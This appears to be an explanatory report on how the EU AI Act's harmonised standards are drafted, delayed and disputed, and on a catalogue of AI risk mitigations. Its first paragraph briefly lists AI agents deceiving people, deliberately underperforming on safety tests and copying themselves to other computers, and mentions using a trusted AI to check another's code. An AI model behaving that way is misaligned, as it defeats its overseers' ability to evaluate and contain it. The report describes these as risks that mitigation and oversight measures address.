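The evidence is weakest for the risks that most concern alignment researchers. The chapter on AI agents, which covers systems that pursue the wrong goal, deceive people, deliberately do badly on safety tests or copy themselves to other computers, has only five measures, three of them experimental. Four are ways of detecting a problem. The fifth makes a system uncertain about its goals so that it turns to people when in doubt. It is the only one that changes how the system is built, which is the kind of safety Holtman has said he prefers. The catalogue's chapter on deployment has further measures for controlling untrustworthy systems, such as having a better-proven AI check the code that a newer one writes,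 but these are also labelled experimental.

A standard would also have to set an acceptable level of risk, which the catalogue does not do. Its entry on risk matrices shows why this is difficult for catastrophic risk. In its example, users score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A chance below 1 per cent scores 1, and a death or more than $10 million in damage scores 5. A small chance of killing thousands of people therefore gets 1 × 5 = 5 points, the same as a near-certain minor inconvenience. The example only illustrates a common method, but a committee that copied it into a standard would have no way to prioritise the disasters the Lab set out to cover.

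### Who has used it

Researchers have used the catalogue. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. The Lab's catalogue supplied 83 of the measures. The paper included measures that fitted its definition and did not test whether they worked. It took another 16 measures from the third draft of the Code of Practice, which it treated as a separate source, so it is not evidence that the Code's drafters borrowed from the Lab.

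It is harder to tell whether JTC 21 used the Lab's work. The committee's drafts are confidential, and because the authors waived their copyright, a finished standard could reproduce an entry without naming them. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists a technical report called "Check List for AI Risks Management" among the committee's unfinished work, alongside the risk management standard. The title resembles the Lab's "risk checklists", and the report may have grown out of the planned annex, though this is not stated in the listing. If it did, the move from annex to technical report would reduce the material's legal weight, because a technical report gives information, not requirements, and a provider could not gain a presumption of conformity by following it.

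Members of the Lab have since worked on a more basic problem, which is that companies and standards bodies have developed different ways of managing risk. One member contributed to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the safety policies of frontier AI developers with international risk management standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. Holtman and three of his co-authors on the catalogue also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a longer study with 29 authors. According to the paper, not every author necessarily endorses all of it.

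Ziosi and colleagues find that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and were meant for systems with a narrow purpose. They list unsolved problems instead of measures, and sort them by cause: scientists may not agree on a method, AI developers' practices may conflict with established risk management, or companies may fail to apply a method that everyone accepts. A standards committee could write an accepted but neglected method into a standard straight away, but better drafting will not help where scientists still disagree about the method.

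## Delays and disputes over the AI Act standards, 2025 to 2026

A safety method can gain legal weight through JTC 21 only if the committee finishes its standards, and most of them are well behind schedule. The Commission's request of 22 May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver, but the final text of the Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. For more than half of the time allowed, the experts were writing standards for a law whose wording could still change.

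### The missed deadline

In August 2024 the committee's chair expected the standards by the end of 2025, according to the timeline that Holtman and Emborg added to the explainer by Pouget and colleagues. By October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, about a year later than the chair had expected. The deadline of 30 April 2025 passed without legal consequences, because a request stays in effect when the standards are late. According to the explainer, the standards bodies had also struggled to deliver on time for medical devices and radio equipment, even when they started early.

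The difficulty is partly due to the European Commission's criteria for accepting standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and, according to the Commission, found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Under the checklist they used, standards should have reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Their requirements should apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

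That is hard to reconcile with the process standards that Pouget and colleagues expect, which rely on the judgement of competent people. A requirement to assemble a team that understands recruitment, for example, applies to the company and not to its software. *Too broad to handle*, a 2024 paper by Mélanie Gornet that the explainer recommends, examines whether standards for individual sectors could solve the problem.

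In mid-2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that refers to the final Act and sets a new deadline of August 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The explainer suggests that providers should ideally have the standards about a year before the duties start, so they would have had too little time even if the standards had arrived by the deadline.

### A faster procedure and a first standard

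In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on an exceptional procedure, which they described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

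The faster procedure weakens Holtman's argument that experts can always decide not to agree, because most experts see a draft only when it is nearly finished, and their countries may never get a formal vote on it. CEN and CENELEC say the measure is temporary and the enquiry is still open to everyone. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and attributes them to a tension between speed and consensus.

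The first draft to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management, which was submitted on 30 October 2025 according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2025). It went to a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

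CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", but for now it only supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can use the standard to organise its testing, documentation and responsibilities, and gains the presumption of conformity for that part of the law. But the standard does not specify how to measure whether the rankings are accurate or biased. A provider of face recognition also still needs a notified body, because the standards for the system itself are missing.

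The other drafts were less advanced. The table combines ETUC's December 2025 newsletter with the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). "In development" covers every stage before publication, so some of these drafts may have completed their enquiry.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | At public enquiry | Published |
| Risk management | Experts working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration | In development |
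| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for January | In development, as three separate parts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February | Draft on computer vision in development; no general standard among the main drafts |
| Cybersecurity | Experts rewriting the draft after the Commission found it inadequate | In development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected within weeks | In development |
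| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February | In development |

JTC 21 had 18 published standards and reports in July 2026 and was working on another 35, but most of these do not answer the Commission's request. One published standard, for example, sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need.

The rush also affected the planned Risk Catalogue, the annex for which Holtman had written his style guide. ETUC reported that the committee had set contributions aside to finish the risk management standard sooner, and would start a separate catalogue project in 2026. That project is probably the technical report on a risk checklist that Portail Qualité lists. If so, a provider will be able to follow the whole risk management standard without using the catalogue.

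### The postponement

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have started the high-risk duties some months after the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards or other support tools were available. The latest start dates would have been 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 16 and 12 months later than the original dates. The law as adopted drops the link to standards and fixes the start dates at those two deadlines. The European Parliament and Council (2026) approved the text in June, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

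Fixed dates matter for Holtman's case. Under the proposal, a dispute over a standard could have delayed the duties, though not beyond the latest dates. Experts who refused to accept a weak test could have caused such a delay, and a company that disliked the law would have had a reason to prolong the dispute. Under the adopted law, the duties start on the fixed dates even if a standard is late. A company might still prolong a dispute in the hope of a second postponement, since legislators have already moved the dates once.

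The delay weakens the "demand pull" that Holtman expected from regulation. Until December 2027, the company with the ranking software has no duty under the AI Act to judge whether the remaining risk of unfair rejections is acceptable, so it has less reason to pay for research into the question. The original date would have created that demand sooner, but on 2 August 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standard for the Act. Providers would have had to interpret the requirements themselves, and most of those with uses in Annex III would also have assessed their own systems. The postponement therefore removes 16 months of binding but poorly specified duties, and whether it improves safety later depends on what the experts do with the time.

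Providers do not have much time to prepare. If they need a year, the standards for Annex III uses should be ready by December 2026. CEN and CENELEC aim to finish them in the last quarter of 2026, which would just about meet that date, but most of the drafts were still unfinished in July.

### Who writes the standards

In the explainer they updated in 2025, Holtman and Emborg also report criticism of how the standards are written. Critics say that the work happens behind closed doors, that well-resourced technology companies dominate it, and that bad-faith participants can exploit it. Some doubt that the standards system suits digital technology at all. Holtman and Emborg do not say how far they agree.

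The Commission promised in 2022 to improve the governance of European standardisation and asked for comments in 2023 and 2024. Some respondents thought the system worked well. Others wanted major changes, often including more independent academics and more money to support them. The experts are unpaid and, by default, do not get their travel costs back. According to the explainer, broader participation could make the results more trustworthy and give the committee enough people to finish on time. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has since proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation that governs the system. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

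Hallensleben (2025) counted about 200 experts in the committee, JTC 21, and more than 1,000 in the national committees behind it. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions and small businesses. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, took part through national delegations.

It is harder to find out whom the experts work for. In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent them a questionnaire. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. But the results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, and the Commission gives no response rate. If, for example, 100 of 200 experts answered, 55 of those came from outside industry, and everyone who did not answer worked for a company,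 the share from outside industry would be 27.5 per cent. An "independent" may also be a consultant with technology companies as clients. A headcount also does not show who has the time to write the text, and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting has an advantage over a volunteer in this respect.

Companies also want different things. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, to learn how firms are dealing with the coming standards. They paid particular attention to start-ups and smaller companies, which may find a long and complicated standard more of a burden than large competitors do. Interviews with prospective users can reveal such problems, but they cannot establish who dominates the drafting. Small firms have some influence on the drafting because their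 association, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It argued that the Commission had a duty to make the process open. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents to be public, for consultants to name their clients, and for a better balance of interests.

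The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgments therefore do not apply to drafts or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude AI providers whose expertise the committee needs.

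CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in an annex to the reply. Their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, but anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. Outsiders still cannot learn from any of this who proposed or opposed a clause. Under the code of conduct, members such as Holtman may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

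In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified its own role but that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she points out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

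Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The rewriting of the cybersecurity draft supports the second finding. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her decision concerns how the Commission supervises the process and does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Outsiders still cannot check this because the committee's membership is too opaque.

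### Joining the committee now

Commission officials told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise largely explained the delays. The experts working on datasets were asking for more contributions at the time. If the questionnaire is roughly right about the committee's membership, JTC 21 lacks particular skills more than it lacks people from outside industry. This strengthens the case for following Holtman's advice if a researcher can write, say, a reproducible test of robustness. It is weaker support for a general appeal to join, because another member who mainly objects to other people's text could slow down a group that already has hundreds of requests to answer.

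A newcomer in late 2026 would also arrive after the experts had made many of the decisions about the first editions, and the boards reserved the small drafting group for people who were already active. The separate risk catalogue and the second editions offer more room for new ideas. Researchers with less time can comment through a member country during a public enquiry without joining a national standards body.

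A comment on a draft standard may take years to have any effect. If a researcher shows during the enquiry that a test is faulty, but the national bodies approve the draft anyway and skip the formal vote, the correction has to wait for the next edition. Once the Commission has cited the first edition, providers can rely on the faulty test and still receive the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, but only the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.
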